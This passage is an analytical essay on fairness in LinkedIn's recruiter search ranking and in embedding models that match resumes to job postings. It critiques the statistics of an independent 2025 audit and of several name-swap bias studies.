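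The argument works only if the filters identify qualified people equally well in both groups. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men could do a job, but a filter on job title finds only 400 of the women and 600 of the men. Reordering the results cannot help the 600 women the filter missed. DetGreedy puts 40 women and 60 men in the top 100, and MinSkew@100 is zero, but a capable woman has a 4% chance of appearing in the top 100, compared with 6% for a capable man.

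In August 2022, LinkedIn added "diversity nudges" to Recruiter. When a search returns an unbalanced pool, Recruiter shows the ratio of men to women and suggests skills, locations or companies to add to the search (Thier, 2022, *Corporate America is still too male*). In a demonstration described in HR Brew's *Everything you need to know about LinkedIn's new DEI recruiting tool* (2022), adding one location raised women's share of the results for software engineers from 20% to 35%.

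That is 75% more women in a proportional top 100. In the 2018 experiment, re-ranking gave the worst-represented group about 28% more places. The comparison is rough because LinkedIn ran the demonstration itself and a nudge only works if the recruiter accepts it. But it suggests the choice of filters can matter more than the order of the results.

A higher share for women doesn't necessarily help the women who were already in the pool. If the first location had 1,000 engineers, 200 of them women, a proportional top 100 would include 20 women, so each woman would have a 10% chance of a place. Adding a second location with 500 women and 500 men would raise women's share to 35%, but each woman's chance, like each man's, would fall to 5%, because twice as many people would be competing for the same 100 places.

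### A different definition of fairness

*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a company policy that divides fairness into "equal AI treatment", for the scoring models, and "product equity", for the rest of the product. The policy requires the models to provide equal treatment by default, and assigns diversity nudges and re-ranking for representation to product equity.

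For recruiter search, equal treatment means *predictive parity*, where the outcome the model predicts is equally likely for women and men with the same score. If 30 of every 100 men with a certain score reply positively, 30 of every 100 women with that score should too.

A ranking can meet this standard and still give women much less exposure. In the ten-person example above, the tool satisfies predictive parity because it correctly predicts that men will answer 30% of messages and women 24%. Yet equally qualified women get only 17% of the exposure from an impatient reader. Because the tool already meets the standard, any correction has to come from product equity.

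The 2019 paper presented re-ranking as a way to achieve equal opportunity. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues use almost the same phrase, "equal opportunity for equally qualified candidates", to describe predictive parity. The two standards can conflict. When DetGreedy put a woman with a score of 0.84 above a man with 0.88, it improved representation but, if the scores were accurate, also put the less promising candidate first.

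Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that equal treatment may preserve the status quo and call this a conscious choice. They argue that engineers working on one model can't be expected to decide how far to compensate for social inequality, and that people who understand the whole product should make such decisions. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but a job seeker would learn little from an assurance that LinkedIn's models treat women and men equally about whether recruiters see them in equal proportion.

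The policy also describes a related problem with groups that have rarely used the site. The model has few successful outcomes to learn from, so it gives even their strongest members low scores. Recruiters then don't see these members, so there are no new outcomes to correct the scores. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues suggest using a small share of sessions, for example 5%, to show people who may be qualified but whom the model can't yet score accurately, so that later versions could learn from the results.

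Their case study covers a different feature, "People Also Viewed", which suggests profiles to members. Women formed more connections than men with the same score, which means the feature's model scored women too low. Adding a broad set of other member information reduced the gap only from 13.3% to 13.1%. Adjusting the scores by gender removed it in offline tests. The paper has no such results for recruiter search, so it doesn't show whether Recruiter's models met the new standard.

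Race is also difficult to handle because DetGreedy requires a group label for each candidate. Behzad and colleagues report that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity. The company has a method for estimating the rest, but it combines the estimates into group totals and discards them after each measurement. LinkedIn can therefore use the estimates to check a ranking for racial disparities but not to re-rank individual people.

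### What Recruiter runs now

LinkedIn continued to describe Recruiter's results as representative after the 2019 paper. In *Improve Gender Representation in Your Candidate Pools with These Diversity Features*, its 2022 announcement of the nudges, it wrote that it had always done its "best to provide representative results". In an undated statement on the trade site Onrec, the company says the results reflect the gender mix of the available talent pool, and introduces an option to hide candidates' names and photos.

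Neither statement names the algorithm. Behzad and colleagues could trace DetGreedy in LinkedIn's publications only as far as 2019, but they concluded from their 2025 audit that the company probably still adjusts results by group in some way. They never saw a diversity nudge, though they were using Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version with fewer features, so LinkedIn may still offer nudges in the full product.

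The newest part of Recruiter is Hiring Assistant, an AI agent that LinkedIn released to all customers as a paid add-on in September 2025. According to ERE Weekly, a recruiting newsletter, it turns job descriptions and a recruiter's notes into a list of qualifications and matches profiles to them. It thus helps determine who counts as qualified, which recruiters used to do with their own filters. If it leaves out suitable women more often than suitable men, re-ranking the remaining candidates won't add those women back to the results.

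LinkedIn doesn't appear to have published a test of gender representation in the assistant's selections. It still cites replies as a sign of success. In Recruiting News Network's *LinkedIn's first agent, Hiring Assistant, expands availability globally after first year*, a LinkedIn representative says the assistant's better matches affect how often candidates accept recruiters' messages.

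## The independent audit of LinkedIn recruiter search

Until 2025, only LinkedIn had measured gender representation in its recruiter search. Behzad and colleagues then tested the tool from outside. Women were underrepresented on the first page of results in nearly every job-specific search, but the gap seemed to have almost closed by the fourth page. The first page matters because recruiters typically start at the top and may never reach later pages. Chance and hidden profiles could account for much of the reported skew, and the audit's design can't show what causes the rest.

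### What a Recruiter Lite account shows

Behzad and colleagues, of Stony Brook University, the University of Southern California and Princeton, ran the audit without LinkedIn's permission or knowledge. The full version of Recruiter would have required an established company, a meeting with a LinkedIn representative and many thousands of dollars a year per user. They instead used Recruiter Lite, which costs $170 a month and is open to almost anyone with an active profile and a believable reason for wanting it.

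The cheaper version shows at most 1,000 people per search and 2,000 different people per day. It doesn't show who has marked themselves as open to work. Most importantly, it identifies only people within three steps of the account holder in LinkedIn's network of contacts, a group the auditors estimate at about 4.5 million. Anyone further away appears as an anonymous "LinkedIn Member", and the auditors skipped these entries.

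A program entered the searches and copied the information in each result. It never opened a profile, because LinkedIn uses a recruiter's clicks to adjust later rankings.

The auditors ran 78 different searches from New York State between December 2024 and May 2025 and recorded about 26,000 candidates. Forty were general searches for a job title, such as pharmacist or civil engineer, in the New York City area. The auditors copied the first 200 results on five consecutive days, then repeated the whole process to collect fuller lists of the candidates' experience and skills.

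The other 38 searches were job-specific. An OpenAI model turned real job postings into queries with several requirements each, and the auditors narrowed each query until it returned no more than about 1,000 people. They could then see the whole pool and use women's share of it as the reference share. They repeated many of these searches on later days.

Some searches returned far more hidden profiles than others, with 125 in the first 200 results for carpenters and none in the first 200 for software developers. The main analysis leaves out searches with 15% or more hidden profiles, and the charts of Skew@k use only the 12 job-specific searches with about 1% or less. Eleven of those 12 are for technology or data jobs, probably because the account holder's contacts work in that field.

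### Inferring gender and race from names

LinkedIn doesn't show recruiters a candidate's gender or race, so the auditors inferred both. For gender, they checked whether US Social Security records list a first name more often for girls or for boys, and used two commercial services for names that weren't in the records. About 600 people (2.3%) still had no label. Two auditors also labelled 5,700 profiles by hand, using full names and any photos, and their labels matched the automatic ones 95% of the time.

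Race was much harder to infer. LinkedIn's method combines names with location, but the auditors didn't have candidates' locations, so they used software that relies on first and last names alone. With four racial categories, two people who labelled 400 profiles by hand agreed with each other 82% of the time and with the software 65.5% of the time on average. When the auditors merged the categories into non-Hispanic White and everyone else, agreement rose to 88% between the two people and 72% with the software. The 72% is still poor, because guessing between two categories would produce agreement about half the time.

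These percentages measure agreement between the software and people who also judged from names and photos. They don't show how often either matched a candidate's own description.

Labelling errors usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose women are 30% of the pool and 20% of the top 25. If the software mislabels 5% of the women and 5% of the men, the measured shares are 32% and 23%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to nine. At an error rate of 28%, the shares are about 41% and 37%, and the gap is only 4.4 points. The general formula is:

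measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2 × error rate)

In this example, women's skew shrinks from −0.41 with perfect labels to −0.33 with 5% errors and −0.11 with 28% errors. Errors of this kind would weaken the audit's gender results only slightly, but they could hide more than half of a real disparity in its race results. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) similarly conclude that auditors of online ads can fail to detect real skew if they ignore labelling errors.

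The formula assumes that errors are equally common at the top and bottom of the list. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compared inferred race with self-reported race in data on car insurance prices in North Carolina. The errors varied with an area's racial mix and income and were related to prices, so a measured disparity could be too large as well as too small.

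The same could happen on LinkedIn. American name records are a poor guide to gender for many Chinese and Indian names. If the software labels many women with such names as men, and these women are especially common on the first page of a search for engineers, the audit will find a shortage of women that doesn't exist. The 95% figure doesn't rule this out, because it covers all names together.

Imana and colleagues also cite a study of Uber users in which estimates based on inferred race overestimated some disparities and underestimated others, but could still help detect which group was worse off. This is a reason to trust the direction of the LinkedIn gap more than its exact size.

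*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine items that auditors should disclose when some labels are missing. Behzad and colleagues list the number of hidden profiles in every search, so readers can check their results in some detail.

### Women's share at each depth

For each job-specific search, the auditors subtracted women's share of the top k from women's share of the pool and plotted the result as a colour. Women were underrepresented in the top 25 in nearly every search, with the largest gaps in the first few places. After about 75 places, almost every gap appeared close to zero.

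The colour scale runs from −80 to +80 percentage points, however, so a gap of five points is hard to see. The paper's appendix gives the averages in percentage points. A positive number in the table means the group had a smaller share of the top places than of the pool.

| Top places | Women, job-specific | Men, job-specific | Women, general | Men, general | Women, random order | Men, random order |
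|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 75 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

In the job-specific searches, women's average gap doesn't shrink at all between the 25th place and the 100th.

The table's gaps for women and men are both positive, even in random order. If everyone in a list were either a woman or a man, the two gaps would add up to zero, because a shortage of women would mean an equal surplus of men. The likely reason they don't is that people with hidden or unlabelled profiles take up places in the top k but belong to neither group. This makes each gender appear about three points short, regardless of the ranking. Behzad and colleagues give the same explanation for their race results.

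Subtracting the random-order figures gives a rough correction. After this correction, women in the job-specific searches are underrepresented by about two percentage points in the top 25 and the top 100, and by slightly less in between. That is about half a person in the top 25 and two people in the top 100. In the general searches, women are underrepresented by 1.6 points on the first page and not at all after that.

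Women's gap in the job-specific searches also has a standard deviation of nine points. If the table covers about 30 searches, as the plots do, an average two points away from the random-order figure would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. With that much spread around an average gap of 4.6 points, about three searches in ten should show no shortage of women in the top 25. That is hard to reconcile with the statement that "nearly every" search shows one, unless the first day of each search, the only day the plots cover, differs from the other days.

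Behzad and colleagues conclude from the narrowing gaps that LinkedIn probably still adjusts results by gender. The narrowing is weak evidence because, as Sapiezynski and colleagues point out, any ranking counts as fair once the user has seen all of it. Six of the eight searches with the fewest hidden profiles returned fewer than 200 people, so the top 100 was most of the list. The gap would close under any order, including a random one.

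The auditors didn't have the whole pool for the general searches, so they used two substitutes for the reference share, the mix of the first 200 results and national workforce figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The gaps were much larger with the workforce figures. Women were underrepresented near the top in searches for software developers, civil engineers and construction managers, while men were underrepresented in searches for human resources managers and interior designers. In these examples, the underrepresented sex is the one less common in the occupation, a pattern that a single average for women would partly hide.

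The race results have no consistent direction. In most job-specific searches, White candidates had slightly less than their share, except at the very top of the results. This pattern disappeared in the searches with the fewest hidden profiles. White candidates were underrepresented almost everywhere compared with national workforce figures, but a neutral ranking would give the same result because the New York area has a smaller White share than the country. Because the labels are so unreliable, the audit can't show whether there is a racial disparity.

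### How much of the skew is chance?

The audit's other main result is that average MinSkew@k, the skew of the worst-represented group, was significantly lower than LinkedIn's reported average of −0.011 at all four depths. Behzad and colleagues averaged it over 72 searches, allowing for repeated measurements of the same search.

MinSkew can't be above zero, so chance alone makes its average negative. The last two columns of the next table show how far below zero the average falls for a random order in a large pool.

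| Top places | Average MinSkew in the audit | 95% confidence interval | Random order, 50% women | Random order, 20% women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.360 | −0.418 to −0.302 | −0.19 | −0.26 |
| 50 | −0.278 | −0.338 to −0.217 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| 75 | −0.247 | −0.309 to −0.185 | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| 100 | −0.213 | −0.273 to −0.152 | −0.09 | −0.11 |

A search engine that ignored gender would also fail the auditors' test. Chance accounts for half or more of the skew in the top 25 and up to about half in the top 100, though less in small pools, where the top 100 includes most of the candidates. Hidden profiles may account for some of the rest. If they take up 6% of the places, as the earlier averages suggest, and the test counts them in the same way, they lower every value by about 0.06. Together, chance and hidden profiles would then leave little of the skew unexplained in the top 25, and not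 much more in the top 100.

(The test statistics in the paper's appendix match a comparison with zero instead of −0.011. This doesn't change the result, since the confidence intervals exclude both.)

The auditors recognise part of the problem. In a list of three people, women can make up none, a third, two-thirds or all, so an exact 40% is impossible. They therefore calculate the smallest skew possible with whole numbers of people and subtract it from the size of the observed skew. If women are 40% of the pool, a proportional list of four would include 1.6 women. The skew closest to zero is 0.22, with two women. A list with one woman has a skew of −0.47, which the correction reduces to −0.25.

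This correction adjusts for rounding but hardly at all for chance. With 25 places and 40% women, a proportional list has exactly ten women, so the correction subtracts nothing. But a random order would put seven or fewer women in the top 25 about 15% of the time. Seven women gives a skew of −0.36, which is the average in the audit. The corrected values stay well below −0.011 in the top few places, but many randomly ordered lists would also have values that low.

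A consistent direction is better evidence, because chance should favour women about as often as men. The auditors note that women have the lowest skew at every depth. This is partly because the same shortfall lowers the skew more for a smaller group. If women are 25% of the pool, a list of 25 with two fewer women than their share gives women a skew of about −0.39, while one with two fewer men than their share gives men a skew of only −0.11. When women are the smaller group in most searches, they will usually have the lowest values even if the ranking is neutral.

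The averages by gender are more convincing. In the top 25, women's average skew was 0.18 lower than men's in the job-specific searches and 0.27 lower in the general ones, compared with 0.04 in random order. Women's average was lower in both sets of searches, so they probably had less than their share of the first page. But many of the job-specific searches are for similar software jobs and may return some of the same people, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent searches.

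The published random baseline covers average skew and the other measures, but not MinSkew. To find out how much of the MinSkew result is due to chance, someone could shuffle each list thousands of times and count how often the shuffled lists have a MinSkew as low as the real one.

### Is −0.011 the right comparison?

LinkedIn's MinSkew of −0.011 is an average for the top 100 results, and Geyik and colleagues give no figure for the top 25. Rounding alone makes −0.011 hard to reach at 25. With equal numbers of women and men among the candidates, the best possible split is 12 to 13, which gives a MinSkew of −0.04. LinkedIn's algorithm could therefore work perfectly and still miss −0.011 on the first page of 25 results.

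The comparison at 100 is fairer. The audit's value there, −0.213, is closer to the −0.259 that LinkedIn reported without re-ranking than to its result with re-ranking. The two sets of searches differ in many ways, but the audit provides no evidence that Recruiter Lite users now get lists as balanced as those LinkedIn described.

The lists also don't look like the direct output of DetGreedy, LinkedIn's re-ranking algorithm, which should never leave a group a full place short. An average MinSkew of −0.360 means a group due ten of the first 25 places gets about seven. A typical first page would contain about one mislabelled person and one or two hidden or unlabelled ones. Nearly all of these errors would have to affect the same group to make a compliant list look three places short. LinkedIn may have replaced the algorithm since 2019, or may rank people differently in the Lite version.

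Hidden profiles also make the reference share uncertain. If women are 40% of the visible candidates and 15% of the pool is hidden, women's share of the whole pool could range from 34% (if everyone hidden is a man) to 49% (if everyone hidden is a woman). With 1% hidden, the range is only 39.6% to 40.6%.

The auditors argue that Lite users can't see or contact hidden candidates, so leaving them out matches what these recruiters see. That is reasonable for a study of Recruiter Lite. But LinkedIn might balance the complete list, and the visible part could still have too few women because the women near the top are more often outside the account holder's network than the men are. A recruiter with the full product, or with different contacts, could then see a balanced list.

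### Who stays in the results from day to day

A recruiter may return to the same search for several days, so a candidate who stays near the top has more chances to be seen. The auditors measured turnover near the top with a *churn rate*, the share of a group's members in the top k on one day who are no longer there on a later day. If ten women are in the top 25 on Monday and six of them are still there on Tuesday, women's churn rate is 0.4.

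The table gives the average churn rates for women and men, in that order.

| Days apart | Job-specific, top 25 | Job-specific, top 50 | General, top 25 | General, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 / 0.38 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.39 / 0.34 | 0.25 / 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.32 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.59 | 0.38 / 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.36 / 0.37 | 0.77 / 0.68 | 0.47 / 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.81 / 0.73 | 0.55 / 0.47 |

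The lists change quickly for everyone. After four days, about two-thirds to four-fifths of the people on the first page have been replaced. A new random order each day would replace nearly 90%, so the lists still have some continuity.

Behzad and colleagues report that women's churn was about 0.07 higher than men's at depths 25 and 50. Their statistical model, which covers 48 searches and adjusts for the number of days elapsed, puts the difference at 0.071 at depth 25 but only 0.037 at depth 50. They found no significant gender difference at depths 75 or 100, and no significant difference between racial groups at any depth. The gender difference at depth 50 comes from the general searches and is close to zero in the job-specific ones.

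With eight women in the top 25, a difference of 0.07 means that about one more woman drops out in every two comparisons than if women's churn matched men's. The model also treats the four comparisons for each search as more independent than they are, because all four start from the same women on the first day. The evidence for a difference in the top 25 is fairly good, since the difference appears in both kinds of search and at every interval, but its size is less certain than the published standard error suggests.

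Higher churn doesn't necessarily reduce women's total exposure. If other women replace those who leave, women's share of the page stays the same, and more women appear, each for a shorter time. Spreading attention over more people can be fairer to individuals, as in the rotation that Biega and colleagues proposed. But a woman who drops out before the recruiter reaches her profile doesn't benefit from other women appearing in her place.

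The churn gap may also result from the ranking gap. Someone in 24th place leaves the top 25 by falling two places, while someone in third has to fall 23. If the women on the first page are mostly near the bottom, more of them will drop out even if everyone's rank fluctuates equally. The auditors found no relationship between churn and a group's size, but they don't report checking whether churn depended on starting position. They also couldn't tell whether people left because they had been hired or because the ranking had changed.

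### What could cause the gap

The audit gives reasonable evidence that women were somewhat underrepresented on the first page of results that one Recruiter Lite account saw in early 2025. It doesn't show that LinkedIn ranked women below equally suitable men, because the auditors didn't compare candidates with the same qualifications. Men might have matched the queries better, or they might have replied to messages more often, which matters because LinkedIn also predicts who will reply. Or the models might have scored women too low.

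LinkedIn's own standard is that the top results should reflect everyone who matched the search. The missing comparison matters less for this standard, because a list can fall short of it regardless of why the candidates were ranked in that order.

The auditors collected each candidate's listed education, experience and skills, so they could still estimate a conditional gap, as Chen and colleagues did for the job boards. The regression would omit LinkedIn's data on members' past replies, but it would at least show whether the visible differences between women's and men's profiles account for the gap.

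An experiment would give stronger evidence. In the ad audits that Imana and colleagues describe, researchers run two ads at the same time for the same audience, so that outside conditions affect both equally and any difference in who sees them comes from the platform. The equivalent on LinkedIn would be pairs of profiles that differ only in gender. Behzad and colleagues tried to create artificial profiles, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks hindered them, and they had ethical concerns about showing invented candidates to real recruiters.

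### Access for auditors and LinkedIn's response

Behzad and colleagues ask LinkedIn for four things that would address most of these gaps. Test profiles that only researchers can retrieve would allow a controlled experiment. Direct access to the search system, without the limits of a personal account, would remove the problem of hidden profiles. Protected access to members' own demographic data, or at least totals for each city or state, would reduce the reliance on names and national statistics. Documentation of the ranking would help explain oddities such as the sudden changes in skew at the 25th, 50th and 75th places, where one page ends and the next begins.

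LinkedIn could provide some of this without exposing anyone's personal data. For instance, it could publish Skew@25 for women and men in recent searches, along with the values a random order would have produced. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues describe LinkedIn's 2023 fairness policy, in which the company said it would "explore" audits by vetted outside experts, but it doesn't appear to have published one for Recruiter.

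LinkedIn doesn't appear to have responded publicly to this audit either. Its closest statement came in December 2025, after women reported that their posts reached more people when they hid their gender or made themselves appear male. According to Business Report (2025), LinkedIn said that it doesn't use age, race or gender to decide what appears in the feed, and that changing the gender on a profile doesn't affect how someone's content appears in search. That statement is about members' content rather than recruiter search, and a ranking that doesn't use gender can still place women lower on average.

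The product has also changed since the auditors collected their data. Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn updates its AI-powered hiring bot*, reports that LinkedIn launched Hiring Assistant 2 in September 2026 with better personalisation and candidate matching. An audit of searches typed by hand can't show which candidates the assistant selects. More personalisation would also make it harder to generalise from one account's results to other recruiters.

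## Language models that match resumes to job postings

Behzad and colleagues couldn't tell why women ranked lower on LinkedIn, partly because the women and men in the results had different resumes. Researchers who run a matching model themselves can remove that difference by putting different names on the same resume. Their tests show that a name can change a candidate's rank. But the best-known figures are for how often one group came out ahead, not how much attention the other group lost.

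### From text to rank

Older search tools count the words that a posting and a resume share. Many newer ones use an *embedding model*, a language model that turns a text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Developers train it so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The tool makes one vector for the posting and one for each resume, then ranks the resumes by their *cosine similarity* to the posting, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

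For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. If each vector had only two numbers and the posting were (0.8, 0.6), a resume at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A resume at (1, 0) would score 0.80 and rank below it. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

This method can match a "software designer" to a search for a software engineer, which word counting does badly. But the vector depends on the whole text, so a name or a women's college listed on the resume can also shift the score slightly.

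### What a name swap isolates

In a *name-swap test*, researchers score the same resume several times under names associated with different groups. Only the name changes, so it must have caused any difference in score. Economists have long used the same method with employers, sending them matched applications under different names.

Audits of live searches, like those of the job boards and LinkedIn, come closer than name-swap tests to measuring the exposure people get. A name-swap test isolates the effect of the name in a candidate pool the researchers built, so it would miss a gap that arises because men list more skills or answer more messages.

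### Nine occupations and 27 tests

Later work often starts from *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), which used 554 resumes and 571 job descriptions from public datasets. These covered nine occupations, including chief executives, engineers, designers and schoolteachers. For the main tests, Wilson and Caliskan paired every resume with each of 80 first names, 20 each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a white American.

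The tests covered three openly available embedding models, E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. All three derive from the same base model, and SFR's developers started from E5, so their results aren't fully independent.

For each posting, Wilson and Caliskan kept the 10% of resumes with the highest similarity. They used a chi-square test to check whether the groups' shares of the selected resumes differed more than chance would explain. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison.

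| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White women and white men | 25.9% | 18.5% | 55.6% |
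| White and Black names, equally common | 22.2% | 51.9% | 25.9% |

(The figures in the first row can't be shares of exactly 27 tests, since two tests would be 7.4% and three would be 11.1%. The paper doesn't explain this.)

The last row shows the opposite of the main result. In the main tests, Wilson and Caliskan matched Black men's names with white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text, to reflect the relative size of the two populations. When they instead used white names that were about as rare as the Black ones, the models favoured Black names in most tests.

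The first row therefore combines the effect of race with the effect of having an unusual name. For a man called Demetrius, the reason for his lower rank may not matter much, but the result doesn't establish that these models would also rank a Black man with a common name lower.

The second set of names is also an imperfect comparison. The rarer white names include Ethel, Mildred, Timmy and Scotty, which may suggest an older person or an informal resume. Elmer is listed among the women's names. The frequency counts are rough too, because the count for "May" presumably includes the month.

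Resume length mattered too. When Wilson and Caliskan cut each resume to a name and job title, the share of tests favouring Black names rose from 8.6% to 33.3%, and the share favouring women's names rose from 11.1% to 33.3%. A name makes up more of a short text, so a test on full resumes may not predict results well on a site where many people have short profiles.

### When scores are crowded

A small change in score can move a candidate many places in the ranking or none, depending on how close the other candidates' scores are. In Wilson and Caliskan's data, resumes from the same occupation as the posting scored on average only 0.0437 higher than resumes from other occupations. If accountants score only slightly higher than teachers in a search for an accountant, the accountants' scores may be very close to one another.

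Suppose 100 people match a posting, their scores are evenly spaced, and a different name would lower the score of the person in 20th place by 0.0045, about a tenth of the difference between occupations. The last column assumes a geometric reader who views 30 people on average. Before the name changes, this reader has a 53% chance of seeing the person in 20th place.

| Gap between neighbours | Gap between first and last | New place | New chance of being seen |
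|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.02 | 42nd | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 24th | 46% |
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 20th | 53% |

The same drop in score lowers the candidate by 22 places in the first pool, four in the second and none in the third. An auditor who reports only the score difference therefore leaves out the information about the pool that determines how much the candidate's rank changes.

Real scores usually bunch in the middle and thin out at the top. If 1,000 scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, losing 0.0045 moves someone from 500th place to about 589th, but only from tenth to about 18th. The smaller move matters more because recruiters rarely get as far as the 500th person. It lowers the tenth-place candidate's chance of being seen from 74% to 56%. Larger pools are more crowded, so among 10,000 people the same loss would move the tenth-place candidate to about 21st.

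A name-swap test can also create crowding itself. Wilson and Caliskan's counts imply that the pool for each posting contained every resume from the occupation under all 80 names. For human resources workers, that turns 22 resumes into 1,760 entries, 176 of which make up the top 10%.

If names changed scores by less than the gaps between resumes, the two best resumes would take 160 places under all their names, split equally between Black and white names. The remaining 16 places would go to copies of the third-best resume. If white names scored even a millionth of a point higher, they would take all 16, giving white names 96 places and Black names 80. Across the 27 postings for that occupation, this difference would be highly significant in the chi-square test.

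The teachers had 20 resumes, each under 80 names, for 1,600 entries, so the top 10% would be two resumes under all 80 names, with no disparity. In an ordinary pool, where each resume belongs to one person, such a tiny name effect wouldn't change anyone's ranking in either occupation. The actual name effects may have been much larger, but the number of significant tests can't show that.

### How much exposure does a favoured group gain?

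A statistically significant difference is one that is unlikely to be due to chance, and with enough data even a trivial difference is significant. For accountants, Wilson and Caliskan's study compared 133 resumes, each under 80 names, with 99 postings, so the top 10% contained about 105,000 selections per model. With that many selections, a chi-square test would find a significant difference if white names received 50.3% of them, even though Black names would then have a Skew of −0.006, or 99.4% of their proportional share.

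A test in which Black names got half their proportional share would also add one to the same count, so the 85.1% could come from mostly small disparities, mostly large ones or a mixture. The paper plots the differences in selection rates, which are a better guide to lost opportunity than the count, but people usually quote the counts.

The chi-square test also assumes independent observations, but the same resumes and names recur across postings. Yadav (2026) shows in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* that this kind of repetition can be badly misleading. Yadav, who works at the staffing company Randstad, compared the similarity of men's and women's biographies across embedding models. An initial test treated up to 290 million pairs as independent, although they came from only thousands of people, and returned a p-value of practically zero for a difference of 0.0046.

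Yadav then compared models using 28 professions as the independent units. If Wilson and Caliskan similarly treated each resume or name as one unit, fewer of their 27 tests would probably be significant.

A stricter cut-off can make a disparity worse for candidates but harder for a significance test to detect. Suppose half of the 1,000 people in the earlier bell curve have names that lower their scores by 0.0045. Their selection rate is 84% of the other group's if the tool keeps the top 500, 67% if it keeps the top 100 and 55% if it keeps the top ten. But the top ten would contain on average 3.5 people from the disadvantaged group and 6.5 from the other, and chance often produces a split that uneven in a single list.

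Like Skew@k, a 10% cutoff ignores the order above it, so two groups that each hold half of the top 100 could still get different amounts of exposure.

### Non-uniformity and exclusion

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, separated a preference for certain groups from a general sensitivity to small changes. They tested four commercial embedding models: a small and a large model from OpenAI, one from Cohere and one from Mistral. The main pool held 525 resumes written by a language model, and a second held 1,175 from a public dataset. They used 100 first names for each of four groups.

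Their first measure, *non-uniformity*, follows Wilson and Caliskan. It is the percentage of chi-square tests that find unequal shares of the top 5% or 10% among the four groups. Averaged over the models, the tests found unequal shares for 3.7% of postings, which chance alone could produce at the usual 5% significance level. When the researchers pooled the postings for each occupation, the tests found unequal shares for 30.7% of occupations. They attribute the increase mainly to the larger samples, which make the test more sensitive, and not to a change in the groups' shares. Non-uniformity was also higher for the top 10% than for the top 5% for the same reason.

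Cohere's model produced non-uniform results most often, in 6.9% of postings and 45.5% of occupations. The models favoured different groups. In the top 10%, white women were the largest group in 48% of postings with Cohere's model, and Black men in 4%. With Mistral's model, white men were the largest group in 73% of postings, and white women in 5%.

The second measure, *exclusion*, is the share of the top n resumes that fall out of the top n when the name changes. If two of the top five drop out, exclusion is 40%. Exclusion averaged about 46% across models for the top five. It fell as the list grew longer but stayed above 12% for every model when the tool kept 100 people. OpenAI's two models had the highest exclusion and Cohere's had the lowest.

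Cohere's model did worst on one measure and best on the other. A model can produce unequal results between groups with little exclusion if it lowers the scores of all resumes with Black names by the same small amount. Erratic responses to any change in the text can cause a lot of exclusion without favouring any group.

Seshadri and colleagues tested for erratic behaviour by swapping names within a group, such as one white woman's name for another's. These swaps excluded about as many resumes as swaps that changed race or gender. With Mistral's model, replacing the line breaks in a resume with spaces removed 73% of the top five. Most of the exclusion in these tests is therefore probably due to instability, which is a serious problem for applicants but does not by itself disadvantage one group.

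The effect of swapping names depended on the direction of the swap. With Mistral's model, changing a man's name to a woman's removed 63% of the top five, compared with 28% for the reverse change. The other three models were more sensitive to changing a woman's name to a man's. For race, all the models except Mistral's were more sensitive to changing a white name to a Black one than to the reverse.

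Adding awards, clubs and volunteering to match the assumed identity raised exclusion by 16 percentage points for changes from white to Black and by three points for changes from Black to white. This comparison is less controlled than a name swap because a matching model could treat the added details as different experience. In a published example, the white candidate co-founded a club, while the Black candidate belonged to different organisations.

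### New tests in 2026

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, directly measured how candidates moved in a ranking when their personal details changed. The team, mostly from the staffing company ManpowerGroup, generated 100 candidates for each of five jobs, then made nine more versions of each candidate with different combinations of gender, age, language, disability and distance from work. A fine-tuned embedding model ranked them.

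Yashwant and colleagues rightly conclude that stable scores don't guarantee stable ranks. Average scores shifted by 0.0013 to 0.0074, well within the team's tolerance of 0.02, but candidates moved an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places out of 100, and each version replaced between 8% and 16% of the top ten.

Those moves happened because individual scores shifted by different amounts, not because the average score shifted. The researchers ranked candidates only against others with the same version, so lowering every score equally would have left the order unchanged. Because the rankings never mixed versions, they also can't show whether an older woman with a disability would lose places to candidates without those characteristics. The results come from a single run, with no within-group swaps to show how much of the movement was noise.

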